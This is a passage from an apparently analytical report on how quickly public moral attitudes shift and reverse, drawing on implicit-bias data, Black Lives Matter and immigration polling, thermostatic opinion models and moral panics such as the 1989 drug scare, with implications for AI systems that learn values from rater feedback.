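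A comparison of states suggests the same conclusion. Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit sexuality bias rose in 32 of the 50 states and explicit bias in 27. Chance alone would produce a rise in about 25 states if nothing had changed nationally, so these counts are weak evidence of a general increase. Among conservatives, however, explicit bias rose in 37 of the 41 states with enough data. States that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020 had higher bias on average but not larger increases. Bias among conservatives seems to have risen in both Democratic and Republican states.

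The paper's most surprising result is that young people, who had led the decline in bias, also led the increase. Among younger respondents, implicit racial bias rose from 0.23 to 0.26 and implicit sexuality bias from 0.02 to 0.07. Older respondents' scores changed by only 0.01 on either topic. The paper defines the two groups as under 20 and over 40 in some places, and as under 25 and over 45 in others.

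A finer breakdown of the race data supports this. Implicit bias rose by 0.03 or 0.04 in all four young groups (liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women) and hardly changed in the corresponding older groups.

The same breakdown is hard to reconcile with the result on sexuality. Implicit bias fell by 0.01 to 0.02 among young liberals and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 among young conservatives. With the test's overall mix of 54% liberals, 27% neutrals and 19% conservatives, these changes almost cancel out. For the average among young people to rise by 0.05, bias among the politically neutral ones would have had to rise by nearly 0.2, about as much as the whole sample's bias fell in 14 years. A change in the political mix of young visitors could explain the discrepancy, but the researchers say they reweighted the data to correct for such changes. The largest increase in any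 of these groups, 0.07, was among older liberal women.

It is also unclear how many young people changed their minds. Anyone who was 16 at the start of 2021 had turned 20 by the end of 2024, so comparing people under 20 at those dates mostly compares different people. Charlesworth and colleagues also compared generations and reached the same conclusions, but their youngest generation includes everyone born after 1997, so new teenagers kept joining it. Individual young people may have become more biased, or the teenagers who newly reached the age at which people take the test may have been more biased than those before them.

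### When the trends turned, and whether implicit attitudes turned first

The researchers dated the reversals with an algorithm that divides each series into straight segments and adds a breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes, where that improves the fit enough. The last breakpoint was in December 2019 for age and between April and August 2020 for the other five older implicit series. Explicit attitudes on race, skin tone, disability and body weight turned about a year later, between April and December 2021. Implicit and explicit attitudes on sexuality turned within a month of each other.

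Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes may be an early sign of social change. If so, AI developers could use implicit tests to predict shifts in the values people report. Several facts make the conclusion less convincing.

Part of the reversal in implicit racial bias may be a rebound. The bias dipped in June 2020 and stayed below the 80% forecast interval for the rest of the year. If that dip was temporary, an algorithm that fits straight lines would tend to put a breakpoint near the bottom, and the later rise would be a return to normal. The dip would also have lowered the starting point of the forecast for 2021 to 2024, making the forecast error look larger. A rebound on race can't explain the breakpoints on the other topics.

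Because so many implicit trends turned together, the reversal could also be an artefact of the data. Charlesworth and Banaji argued that technical errors were unlikely to have caused the increases around 2016, because errors would have affected every test at once and those increases began at different times. But in 2020, most of the implicit trends turned within a few months of each other, early in the pandemic. A social upheaval could have caused that, but so could a change in who took the tests and how. The researchers found similar trends among first-time visitors and among people who arrived by different routes, which makes an artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out.

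The earlier data give little sign that implicit and explicit attitudes change in a regular order. The 2022 paper used Granger causality tests, which check whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another based on its own past. For 2007 to 2020, changes in implicit attitudes did not systematically help predict changes in explicit ones, or the reverse. The increases around 2016 appeared only in implicit attitudes. Treating them as a warning would have meant wrongly expecting explicit bias to rise on four topics, so the record contains one false alarm as well as one apparent success.

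### Possible causes

Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether a moral panic could explain the rise in sexuality bias. Google searches about "sexual grooming" increased sharply around 2020 and 2021, as opponents of gay rights spread the claim that gay adults groom children to become gay. Explicit sexuality bias tended to be higher in months with more of these searches. The correlation was 0.33, so searches could account for about 11% of the monthly variation. Implicit bias showed no such correlation. Granger tests with delays of one to six months found no consistent sign that searches preceded or followed changes in bias.

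The researchers conclude that this panic alone did not cause the reversal. That seems right, especially since bias also rose for age and disability, which the panic had nothing to do with. But search volume is a poor measure of how many people believe a claim, because people also look up a phrase to learn what it means. The panic may still have made a smaller contribution, particularly among conservatives.

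They also tested whether hostility to transgender people had spilled over into attitudes toward gay people (see the section on same-sex relations). The two kinds of bias were closely related across states and tended to rise in the same months. But the researchers never found that anti-transgender bias rose before anti-gay bias, and they found some evidence of the opposite order in the earlier part of the period.

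The researchers suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity, political conflict and hostile rhetoric together made people feel threatened and more willing to blame other groups, which would account for a rise in bias across many topics at once. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it has so many parts that it would fit almost any reversal around 2020.

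### The objection from polls

Charlesworth and the psychologist Eli Finkel presented the results in a *New York Times* essay. They wrote that anti-gay bias had risen by around 10% in four years, especially among the youngest adults. UnHerd, an opinion website, used the essay as an example of researchers overselling their conclusions. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) gave a fuller reply based on polls in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*

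They point out that men born in the 2000s have much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and much more liberal views than older men. This is good evidence against the idea that young men are unusually hostile to gay rights, but it does not show whether young people's views changed after 2020. In the Project Implicit data, young people also remained far less biased than older people (0.07 compared with 0.27).

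Timing is a stronger objection. Gallup's measure of moral acceptance of same-sex relations kept rising through Trump's first term and fell only after 2022, about two years after the breakpoint in the Project Implicit data. The delay cannot be explained by explicit attitudes following implicit ones, because Project Implicit's explicit and implicit measures of attitudes toward sexuality reversed at about the same time.

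Cox and colleagues propose that Americans came to see gay people as influential and well represented, and so felt less need for further action. The share who said the country should do more to secure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. Someone could change their answer to that question without becoming less accepting. But the proposal does not explain why fewer people now call same-sex relations morally acceptable, or why conservatives report a stronger preference for straight people.

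Another poll partly supports the claim of a decline among the young. The Advocate reports that support among adults under 30 for laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination fell from 80% in 2015 to about 70% in 2025, mainly because of young Republicans. The polls and the website data are most consistent in showing that conservatives, including young ones, have become less accepting of gay people. They do not support the idea that young Americans in general have turned against gay people.

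### The same attitudes in other countries

*International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair, 2025) used Project Implicit's international sites to follow 1.4 million people in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019. Explicit bias fell on all five topics, by between 18% (body weight) and 43% (sexuality). Implicit bias on sexuality fell by 36%, while implicit bias on race, age and body weight stayed about the same.

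Implicit sexuality bias fell in 25 of the 28 countries for which the *Online Supplement for International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* gives figures for both 2009 and 2019, and explicit sexuality bias fell in 27. The clearest exception was South Korea, where both rose. Some national samples were small, so modest changes in a single country mean little. In Yates (2025), *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups*, Kurdi attributes the general decline to social movements, more people coming out, and more frequent and varied portrayals of gay people in the media.

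Implicit skin-tone bias, by contrast, fell at first, then rose, and ended about 20% higher, with increases in 23 of the 29 countries that have both figures. In the United States, however, it fell by 25% between 2007 and 2020. Kurdi notes that in many countries prejudice about skin tone is separate from prejudice about race, for example where darker skin carries a stigma among people of the same race. Explicit skin-tone bias fell over the decade, so this is another case in which explicit attitudes had not followed implicit ones, at least by 2019. The international data end that year, too early to show whether the American reversal of 2020 happened elsewhere.

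## Racial justice and immigration: opinion that moved and returned within years

Implicit racial bias among visitors to Project Implicit dipped in June 2020, just after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. Millions of Americans joined the protests that followed. Support for Black Lives Matter, the movement most closely associated with the protests, was very high that June but fell steeply by September. Opinion on immigration swung more slowly. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, then fell back within a year.

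### Support for Black Lives Matter

Since June 2020, Pew Research Center has asked members of its standing panel whether they support or oppose the Black Lives Matter movement. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 95 September 2021 Final Topline* (2021) gives the figures up to 2021, its *Support for the Black Lives Matter Movement Has Dropped Considerably* gives those for 2022 and 2023, and *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter in the 5 Years* (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025) gives the latest.

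| Survey | Strongly or somewhat support |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 67% |
| September 2020 | 55% |
| September 2021 | 55% |
| 2022 | 56% |
| 2023 | 51% |
| February 2025 | 52% |

Support fell by 12 points in about 14 weeks, then by only three more in over four years. The September 2020 survey had 10,093 respondents and a margin of error of ±1.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the first drop. Pew Research Center (2020) found that support among white adults fell from 61% to 45% over the same 14 weeks.

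The size of the rise is less certain, because Pew has no comparable reading from just before the murder. A telephone poll found 55% support in 2017, but Horowitz (2021), in *Support for Black Lives Matter declined after George Floyd protests*, warns that the change of method may make this figure incomparable with later ones. If the normal level was instead 52%, as it was in 2025, support had lost 12 of its 15 extra points by September 2020. It would have lost half of the 15 in about nine weeks if it fell at a steady rate, or in about six if it fell fastest at first. In either case, and also if the normal level was 55%, support lost half of its rise in less than three months.

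Many people evidently formed a firm view against the movement, so fading interest does not fully describe what happened. Strong opposition rose from 17% to 30% and was still 28% a year later, while strong support fell from 38% to 29%. If people had simply stopped caring, we would expect more lukewarm answers, but the share who somewhat supported or somewhat opposed the movement fell slightly, from 42% to 40%.

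People can also oppose a movement without rejecting its aims. Horowitz and colleagues report that the share of adults who thought the country had not gone far enough in giving Black people equal rights with white people was 45% in 2019, 49% in September 2020 and 43% in 2025. This share changed much less than support for the movement, though Pew may have missed a higher reading in June 2020. Views of the police changed more. In June 2020, 65% said police were doing only a fair or poor job of treating racial and ethnic groups equally, at least ten points more than in 2016. By 2023, views were more favourable again.

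### The drop in racial bias, and who took the test

Primbs, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, tracked bias day by day through 2020, using up to 428,855 race tests that white Americans completed on Project Implicit. Bias dropped abruptly once the protests began, and implicit bias then gradually rose again. The researchers had preregistered a different prediction, that bias, which was already falling slowly, would start to fall faster.

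Average implicit bias fell from 0.258 in the four weeks before the protests to 0.195 in the four weeks after they began. This drop of 0.063 is about two-thirds as large as the fall among all the site's American respondents between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias changed less. Respondents rated their warmth toward Black people and toward white people on scales from 1 to 11. They already gave Black people the higher rating, and the gap widened by 0.11 points.

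The protests also changed who took the test. The average age of respondents rose from 32 before the protests to almost 40 afterwards, and the later respondents described themselves as more liberal. Older people tend to score higher on implicit bias, so the change in age cannot explain a drop, but liberals tend to score lower, so the change in politics could.

To correct for this, Primbs and colleagues reweighted respondents so that the before and after groups matched on age, gender and politics. Weighting roughly halved the four-week drop in implicit bias, to 0.034, and nearly eliminated the drop in explicit bias. Over the first week, the weighted drop in implicit bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

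Some of the remaining drop could come from differences between visitors that the site did not record. Most visitors normally take the test for school or work, but their average age rose by more than seven years that June, which suggests that many came for another reason. People worried about racism may have been especially likely to come, whatever their age or politics. Primbs and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in implicit bias to the protests only on the assumption that age, gender and politics were the only differences that mattered.

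The paper found that implicit bias rose by about 0.0002 a day after the protests began. At that rate, it would regain half of the unweighted drop of 0.063 in about five months, and half of the weighted drop in about three. These estimates are rough because the paper rounds the daily rate to one significant digit, and the true figures could be anywhere from two to seven months. If the usual visitors gradually came back, part of the rise reflects a change in the sample, and attitudes returned more slowly than these estimates imply.

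Radboud University's *Black Lives Matter protest* found that bias had almost returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The return was less complete in the previous section's reweighted series, where implicit racial bias stayed below its forecast range for the rest of 2020.

The evidence that explicit bias rose again is weak. Primbs and colleagues say it did as attention to the protests faded, but they found no significant change in its trend after the protests began. White respondents' ratings of Black people kept getting warmer over the rest of 2020.

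Primbs and colleagues expected social norms to explain the change. If people adjust their attitudes to what they think others approve of, the change should be larger in states with more protests, more Google searches for Black Lives Matter or more Democratic voters. They found no consistent evidence of any of these patterns. State averages may be too coarse to show them, because other research suggests that a protest affects opinion only within a few miles. But respondents also came to think that society viewed Black people less favourably while their own bias fell, so perceived norms and private attitudes moved separately, as they did after the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling.

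### Was 2020 different from the earlier protests?

An earlier wave of protests, from 2013 to 2016, coincided with a more sustained change. *Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes Changed During Black Lives Matter* (Sawyer and Gampa, 2018) analysed data from 1,369,204 participants from 2009 to 2016. After adjusting for changes in who took part, it found that implicit attitudes were less pro-white during the movement than before it, and became steadily less pro-white as the movement went on.

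However, their data end in 2016, the year the temporary increase in bias described in the previous section began. With one more year of data, the sustained three-year fall looked partly temporary. By 2020, when bias had resumed its decline, the fall looked lasting again. Bias also fell over the period as a whole, so it would be somewhat lower during the movement than before it even if the protests had no effect. The day-by-day data from 2020 are better evidence that something happened at a particular moment.

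The pandemic, as well as the protests, may have affected racial bias in 2020. *Disentangling effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and Black Lives Matter protests* (2025) began from a theory that reminders of death make people more hostile to other groups, which would imply that the pandemic increased bias. But in 82,639 tests, implicit anti-Black bias was lower in April and most of May 2020 than in the same weeks of 2019, so some of the fall came before Floyd's murder. Part of that earlier fall may be the long-run decline in bias, which is lower in almost any year than in the year before. A gradual influence such as the pandemic could explain a difference between years, but could not easily explain an abrupt drop in June.

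*A Racial Reckoning* (2025) found that racial attitudes changed after the murder, but in ways that depended on the measure and on respondents' party and race. It compared three measures: what people named as the country's most important problem, how favourably they rated white and Black people, and implicit associations.

Primbs argues that the 2020 drop did not last because attention faded and no lasting policy changes followed, and contrasts it with the legalisation of same-sex marriage. This explanation is plausible, but the changes in marriage law discussed earlier are only weak evidence that policy affects attitudes.

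Some effects of the protests lasted longer than others. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes research finding that the protests first moved opinion in a conservative direction but had increased progressive support by November 2020. During part of that period, Pew's surveys showed support for the movement itself falling. An event can evidently make a movement less popular while winning people over to some of its aims, so a learner that tracked only support for the movement, or only support for its aims, would misjudge the other.

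### Immigration under three presidencies

Gallup asks whether immigration should be kept at its present level, increased or decreased. The results below are from Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026). The last column gives the share who say immigration is, on the whole, a good thing for the country.

| Poll | President | Decrease | Increase | A good thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 28% | 34% | 77% |
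| 2021 | Biden | 31% | 33% | 75% |
| 2022 | Biden | 38% | 27% | 70% |
| 2023 | Biden | 41% | 26% | 68% |
| 2024 | Biden | 55% | 16% | 64% |
| 2025 | Trump | 30% | 26% | 79% |
| 2026 | Trump | 29% | 31% | 73% |

The share wanting less immigration rose by 27 points in the four years to June 2024, then fell by 25 points by June 2025. Gallup polls only once a year, so we can't tell when in that last year half the rise had been reversed. Even the first half of the rise lasted only a few years before mostly reversing. Cohort replacement is far too slow to explain either change.

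Both swings happened during a much longer change. In 1995, 65% of Americans wanted less immigration and 7% wanted more. In the latest figures, 29% want less and 31% want more. The data from 2020 to 2024 alone show a public turning against immigration, but the public was still somewhat more favourable to it in 2024 than in 1995.

Republicans' views changed the most. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports that 88% of them wanted less immigration in 2024 and 48% in 2026. It suggests that some felt the problem was being dealt with once their party took office and began strict enforcement. If Republicans made up about 28% of the sample, as in Gallup's May 2024 poll, their 40-point shift accounts for only about 11 of the 26 points by which the national figure fell, and independents and Democrats must account for the rest.

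### Why the answer can change when the value does not

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warmer. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien described public opinion in similar terms:

preference for more = preferred level − current policy

People ask for more government action when policy falls short of the level they prefer, and for less when it exceeds that level. This pattern, called thermostatic opinion, means that a change in policy can reverse people's answer even though the level they prefer has stayed the same.

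The effect on a survey can be large. In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, each person has a fixed view of how many immigrants it should admit each year.

| Preferred number a year | People | Answer when 1 million arrive | Answer when 1.5 million arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 30 | Decrease | Decrease |
| 1 million | 40 | Keep at present level | Decrease |
| 1.5 million | 30 | Increase | Keep at present level |

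In the thermostatic model, the share of people who want less immigration can jump from 30% to 70% without anyone changing their mind about the right number of immigrants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* describes survey answers in this model as signals to politicians. Someone who says they are very concerned about an issue may only mean that politicians are not concerned enough.

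If the model explains the immigration swing, answers to questions that mention the current level of immigration should change more than answers to questions about a fixed policy. We can check this with Gallup's polls.

| Position | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease immigration | 55% | 30% | 29% |
| Hire significantly more border patrol agents | 76% | 59% | 49% |
| Immigration is a good thing | 64% | 79% | 73% |
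| Deport all immigrants living in the country illegally | 47% | 38% | 39% |
| Offer immigrants living in the country illegally a chance of citizenship | 70% | 78% | 75% |
| Offer the same to those brought illegally as children | 81% | 85% | 81% |

Answers to the two questions about wanting more or less than the present amount moved by 26 and 27 points over the two years. Answers to the other questions all ended within nine points of where they began. The thermostatic model predicts this pattern, which suggests that much of the swing was a response to circumstances.

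But the model does not account for everything. The share calling immigration a good thing rose by 15 points in one year. Among Republicans it rose by 25 points, then fell by 14 the next year. The question asks about immigration "today", so some people may have been judging current policy. Others may have been expressing approval of the president, or may have changed their minds about immigration. Total support for offering citizenship to immigrants living in the country illegally rose by 8 points from 2024 to 2025, while the share strongly in favour rose by 18 points, from 28% to 46%. A value learner that gave extra weight to strong feelings would have recorded a larger change than one that counted only how many people were in favour.

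### Partisan issues, nonpartisan issues and cultural shifts

The thermostatic model seems to require people to know what the government is doing, but many pay little attention to policy. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) propose an implied thermostatic model that requires less knowledge. In this version, people respond to what they assume the party in power will do, for example that Democrats will move policy to the left. The equation uses the party in power in place of current policy.

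This works only if the parties take consistently different positions. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, built 66 measures of opinion on particular areas of policy and found that the model succeeded where the parties regularly opposed each other and failed elsewhere. Atkinson and colleagues divide issues into three types:

- Partisan issues, on which the parties offer clear alternatives. Opinion moves against the party in power, so it tends to reverse when the other party takes over. Most of the questions that interest political scientists are of this type.
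- Nonpartisan issues, which divide the public along other lines. Party control gives people no useful clue about policy, so opinion does not follow changes of government.
- Cultural shift issues, on which the preferred level itself changes. Atkinson and colleagues call this absolute change and say that it reflects shifting social values and produces long-term trends. There are few such issues, but they include racial attitudes and gender equality.

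Approval of interracial marriage is a clear example of a cultural shift. Support for the death penalty has moved over decades without reversing at each change of government. In that respect it resembles a nonpartisan issue, although the parties now disagree sharply about it.

Opinion on immigration is harder to classify. If it were simply a partisan issue, the share of Americans who want less immigration should rise under Democratic presidents and fall under Republican ones. The table gives Gallup's first and last readings of that share under each president since 1993.

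| President | First reading | Last reading | Change | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton (Democrat) | 65% | 38% | −27 points | No |
| George W. Bush (Republican) | 43% | 39% | −4 | Yes, but within sampling error |
| Obama (Democrat) | 50% | 38% | −12 | No |
| Trump (Republican), first term | 35% | 28% | −7 | Yes |
| Biden (Democrat) | 31% | 55% | +24 | Yes |
| Trump, second term to 2026 | 30% | 29% | −1 | Too small to tell |

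Under two of the three Democrats, opinion moved strongly in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The changes between presidents fit the model better. The share wanting a decrease rose by 11 points between the last reading under Bush and the first under Obama, and fell by 25 points between the last under Biden and the next under Trump. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* suggests that opinion on race and immigration may have a new thermostatic dynamic, and a recent change would explain why the model does so much better after 2017 than before. If immigration became a partisan issue only as the parties moved apart on it, it changed from one type of issue to another partway through the series. But one large rise and one large fall since 2017 are too few to establish a regular pattern.

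People also respond to things other than party control. In January 2019, during Trump's first term, 75% wanted significantly more border agents, almost the same as under Biden in 2024. In Trump's second term, 59% and then 49% did. Gallup mentions the decline in illegal immigration as a likely influence on recent opinion, and that decline would affect the current situation in Wlezien's equation whichever party was in office.

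The thermostatic model explains opinion on Black Lives Matter less well. Support fell by 12 points in the summer of 2020, while Trump was still president, and neither a new president nor a new policy can explain the speed of that drop. In September 2021, under Biden, support was the same as it had been a year earlier. Democracy Fund attributes the trends on race since 2021 partly to declining media attention and partly to Biden being a less polarising figure on race than Trump.

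### Feedback that asks for more or less

People who give feedback to an AI system often ask for a change from what it does now. Suppose raters want a chatbot's medical answers to have a caution level of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. It currently answers at 4, so they ask for 2 points more caution. The developer overshoots to 8, so they then ask for 2 points less. A learner that treats these requests as values would infer that people had turned against caution, even though they wanted a level of 6 throughout.

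No forgetting factor corrects this mistake. A learner with a short memory follows the latest request and pushes the system back toward too little caution, while one with a long memory averages the two requests to zero. The solution is to rearrange Wlezien's equation:

preferred level = preference for more + current policy

This gives 2 + 4 = 6 for the first round and −2 + 8 = 6 for the second, so the value has not changed. A developer can do this only if the system stores each piece of feedback with a record of its own behaviour at the time.

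The calculation is much harder for public questions. Gallup asks respondents whether they want more or less immigration but not how much, so there is no number to add to the current level. The calculation also depends on what respondents believe the current level is, which under the implied model may depend mostly on which party holds the White House. Comparing two written answers has the same problem if they are about policy. A rater who wanted less immigration in 2024 might have preferred an answer arguing for tighter limits, and might have preferred the opposite answer a year later, even though their ideal level of immigration hadn't changed.

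Asking about a fixed policy reduces the difficulty, as Gallup's questions on citizenship suggest. Developers could also record what raters think current policy is, or ask them directly what level they prefer, though many people may not have a number in mind.

Relative questions can hide a lasting change in values as well as falsely suggest one. Horowitz and colleagues found that 41% of Americans in 2025 thought the country paid too much attention to race and 35% thought it paid too little, almost the same as in September 2020. Media attention to racial justice had declined since then. If people had noticed the decline and still wanted the same amount of attention, more of them should have answered "too little". Either many did not notice, or they had come to want less attention, in which case the steady answers hid a change in their values.

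## Moral panics and fads: drugs, day-care abuse and first names

In September 1989, almost two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that drugs were the most important problem facing the country. A year later, about one in ten did. Sociologists call some bursts of alarm like this moral panics. Fads, such as a first name that is popular for a few years and then disappears, also rise and fall quickly, and researchers have measured them far more thoroughly than panics. If moral opinion followed the same pattern as fads, the designer of an AI value learner could recognise a passing alarm by how fast it arrived.

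### What counts as a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted when two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, caused disturbances at seaside resorts. In Cohen's account, the mass media present some group as a threat to society's values. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the trouble then disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. Some panics lead to changes in the law, while others survive only in folklore.

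Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features by which Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in the standard text on the subject, identify a panic:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as "folk devils", Cohen's name for the villains of a panic.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
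- Disproportion: people exaggerate how common or how dangerous the conduct is.
- Volatility: the alarm starts suddenly and can fade just as quickly.

Garland adds that people in a panic see the conduct as a symptom of wider moral decline. For example, after several teenagers were shot dead in London in early 2007, a Conservative spokesman said authority had collapsed, citing Britain's rates of obesity, asthma and organ donation among his evidence. Police figures at the time indicated that gun crime was falling.

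According to Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, researchers have applied the theory mainly to seven subjects, which include drugs and child abuse.

### Whether anyone can measure disproportion

An analyst has to know how large a fear should be to call it out of proportion, and critics doubt that anyone knows this. In 1986, the criminologist P. J. Waddington attacked a well-known book that had treated British alarm about mugging in the 1970s as a panic. He disputed its robbery statistics and its judgement of how people should respond to violent crime. A year later, Simon Watney argued that sociologists compare the public's picture of events only with their own, not with the facts themselves.

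Garland concedes part of this. The first panic theorists often had more in common with the drug takers and youth groups they studied than with the authorities, and scholars have rarely called an alarm a panic when they shared the moral concern behind it. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet. He found far more of it than he had expected, and instead wrote a book calling for more public concern.

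Garland responds by separating the factual question from the moral one. Some estimates of how many robberies took place are better than others, but people will go on disagreeing about how much outrage a robbery deserves.

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, makes a stronger defence, using the alarm about LSD in the 1960s. Two critics, Cornwell and Linders, had argued both that nobody can measure disproportion and that the public's reaction to LSD was proportionate. Goode points out that these claims contradict each other, then offers evidence that the reaction was excessive. In 1967, the journal *Science* published a poor study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the claim was reported across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 received much less attention. Goode also compares drugs with alcohol. The "crack baby" syndrome of the late 1980s, which turned out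 to be false, caused far more alarm than the well-established harm that alcohol does to fetuses.

False claims are the strongest evidence here, because anyone can check them whatever they think of drugs. The comparison with alcohol shows only that the public treated the two harms inconsistently, and people may have worried too little about alcohol rather than too much about drugs. Goode also counts words such as "epidemic" and "plague" as clues, but people would use them in a justified alarm too.

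A designer choosing a forgetting rate can avoid much of this dispute, because the rate depends only on how long a shift lasts. However, it becomes clear that a panic was short-lived only after it has faded. While it lasts, the consensus is easier to see, so a value learner that trusts a judgement more when more raters agree with it would trust a panic most at its peak.

### The drug scare

Gallup and other pollsters regularly ask Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The table gives the share who named drugs. Most of the Gallup figures come from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. The September 1989 figure comes from a Gallup poll for the Times Mirror newspaper company, published by Pew Research Center (1989). Reason's *Reality Check* (1990) gives the New York Times/CBS News figures.

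| Poll | Gallup | New York Times/CBS |
|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | 27% | |
| September 1989 | 63% | 64% |
| July 1990 | 18% | |
| About September 1990 | | 10% |
| March 1991 | 11% | |
| January 1993 | 6% | |
| January 1997 | 17% | |
| June 2004 | 1% | |

Concern about drugs had been low in the mid-1980s. The share of people who named drugs as the country's most important problem ranged from under 5% to over 60% between 1985 and 1994, according to *News media framing sets public opinion that drugs is the country's most important problem* (Fan, 1996). Much of the rise seems to have come in a few weeks of 1989. The share was 27% in a June and July poll (Los Angeles Times, 1989), about 40% in an August poll (*4 of 10 in Poll Rate Drugs Worst Problem*, Los Angeles Times) and 63% in the Times Mirror poll of 7 to 10 September. Until then, only wars and economic disasters had produced so much agreement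 about the country's most important problem.

The decline took longer. Gallup found that drugs were still the most common answer in mid-1990, although by then fewer than one in five people gave it. Assuming that the normal level was about 5% and that concern fell toward it at a steady proportional rate, the excess halved every four to five months in the Gallup polls and every three to four months in the New York Times/CBS polls.

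An analyst with only one poll a year could have missed the whole episode. The Bureau of Justice Statistics table has no reading for September 1989, so it peaks at 27% in May and then falls to 18% and 11%, which looks like a gentle decline over two years.

News coverage is the most likely cause of the rise. Coverage of drugs in major newspapers, news magazines and wire services quadrupled between June and September 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *63% Call Drugs Nation's Biggest Problem*. All three main television networks gave the subject a week of special attention around President George H. W. Bush's televised speech on drugs, which he gave two days before the Times Mirror interviews began. In Fan's statistical analysis, press descriptions of drugs as a crisis could explain the changes in opinion over the whole nine years. But journalists also had real events to report, including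 a wave of assassinations in Colombia, and editors may cover a subject more because readers are already worried.

Occasional cocaine use fell throughout the drug scare. The federal household survey estimated that 5.8 million Americans had used cocaine in the previous month in 1985, 2.9 million in 1988 and 1.6 million in 1990. But some of the more serious harm grew. The survey's estimate of weekly cocaine users rose between 1985 and 1988, and the national murder rate rose from 1987 to 1991. In the August 1989 poll, nearly seven in ten Black respondents named drugs as the biggest problem, compared with four in ten people overall. Many Black Americans lived in the neighbourhoods where the crack trade did most damage, so at least some of the alarm was well founded.

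The speed at which concern changed is better evidence that it was out of proportion to the harm than the level it reached. The harm from drugs can hardly have doubled between July and September 1989, and it did not fall by 70% over the next ten months, as concern did. Emergency-room patients' mentions of cocaine use fell by 27% between the third quarter of 1989 and the first quarter of 1990. Reason warns that the hospitals were not a random sample and that patients who mentioned cocaine were not necessarily there because of it. Even at face value, that drop is much smaller than the drop in concern.

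The question also measures what people are paying attention to more than what they value. Fewer people may name a problem because another one worries them more. When more people named drugs in 1989, the share naming the economy fell from 34% to 16%. In the summer of 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait and a recession began, which gave people other problems to name. Disapproval of drugs did not fade with the alarm, since support for legalising marijuana in the GSS was at its lowest in 1990. Many people who stopped naming drugs probably disapproved of them at least as much as before.

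A developer who asks raters to choose the most serious of several harms is asking a similar question, and the ranking could change within weeks. Raters' answers should be much steadier if the developer asks whether a practice is wrong.

### The crack sentencing law

Congress passed its harshest law on crack three years before public concern about drugs peaked. In June 1986, the basketball player Len Bias died after taking cocaine, and by October Congress had passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act. The law set a minimum of five years in federal prison for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1. In 1995, the federal Sentencing Commission proposed treating the two forms equally, but Congress rejected the proposal. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the threshold for crack to 28 grams, cutting the ratio to about 18 to 1.

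The original ratio lasted 24 years, while most of the 1989 rise in concern about drugs disappeared within a year. Garland calls moral panics productive because they leave behind agencies, laws and powers that outlast the alarm. He says the American drug panic drove the growth of mass imprisonment, but he also warns against attributing to panic what may be a rational response to a real problem.

Inertia and public support for harsher punishment probably kept the ratio in place. Repealing a law takes a new majority, and legislators have little reason to reopen a subject the public has stopped paying attention to, so the loss of attention that ends a panic can protect the laws it produced. The public was also becoming more punitive about crime in general until the mid-1990s, as the section on the death penalty describes, so the law probably had support in its first decade that did not depend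 on the drug scare. Inertia better explains the years after that.

A law's age shows how long it has gone unrepealed, not how long people have held the view behind it. Laws can therefore mislead a value learner, even though they are public, precise and dated. A learner that treated the 100-to-1 ratio as a statement of American values in 2005 would have been relying largely on judgements from 1986.

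### Day-care abuse

The day-care cases began in August 1983, when a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families and asked them to question their children. Interviewers at a Los Angeles clinic then spoke to several hundred children, often asking leading questions and pressing those who denied abuse. Some children eventually described secret tunnels and the killing of animals. In 1984, prosecutors charged seven people who worked at the school.

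Similar accusations, some involving satanic rituals, followed at day-care centres across the country. Television covered the McMartin case heavily. Therapists, social workers and police officers shared lists of supposed warning signs at training seminars, so investigators in one town could use cases in another to learn what to look for.

| Case | First accusation | Convictions | What happened next |
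|---|---|---|---|
| McMartin, California | 1983 | None | Prosecutors dropped the last charges in 1990 |
| Fells Acres, Massachusetts | 1984 | Gerald Amirault, 1986 | Released on parole in 2004 |
| Wee Care, New Jersey | 1985 | Kelly Michaels, 1988 | An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1993 |
| Little Rascals, North Carolina | 1989 | Robert Kelly, 1992 | An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1995 |
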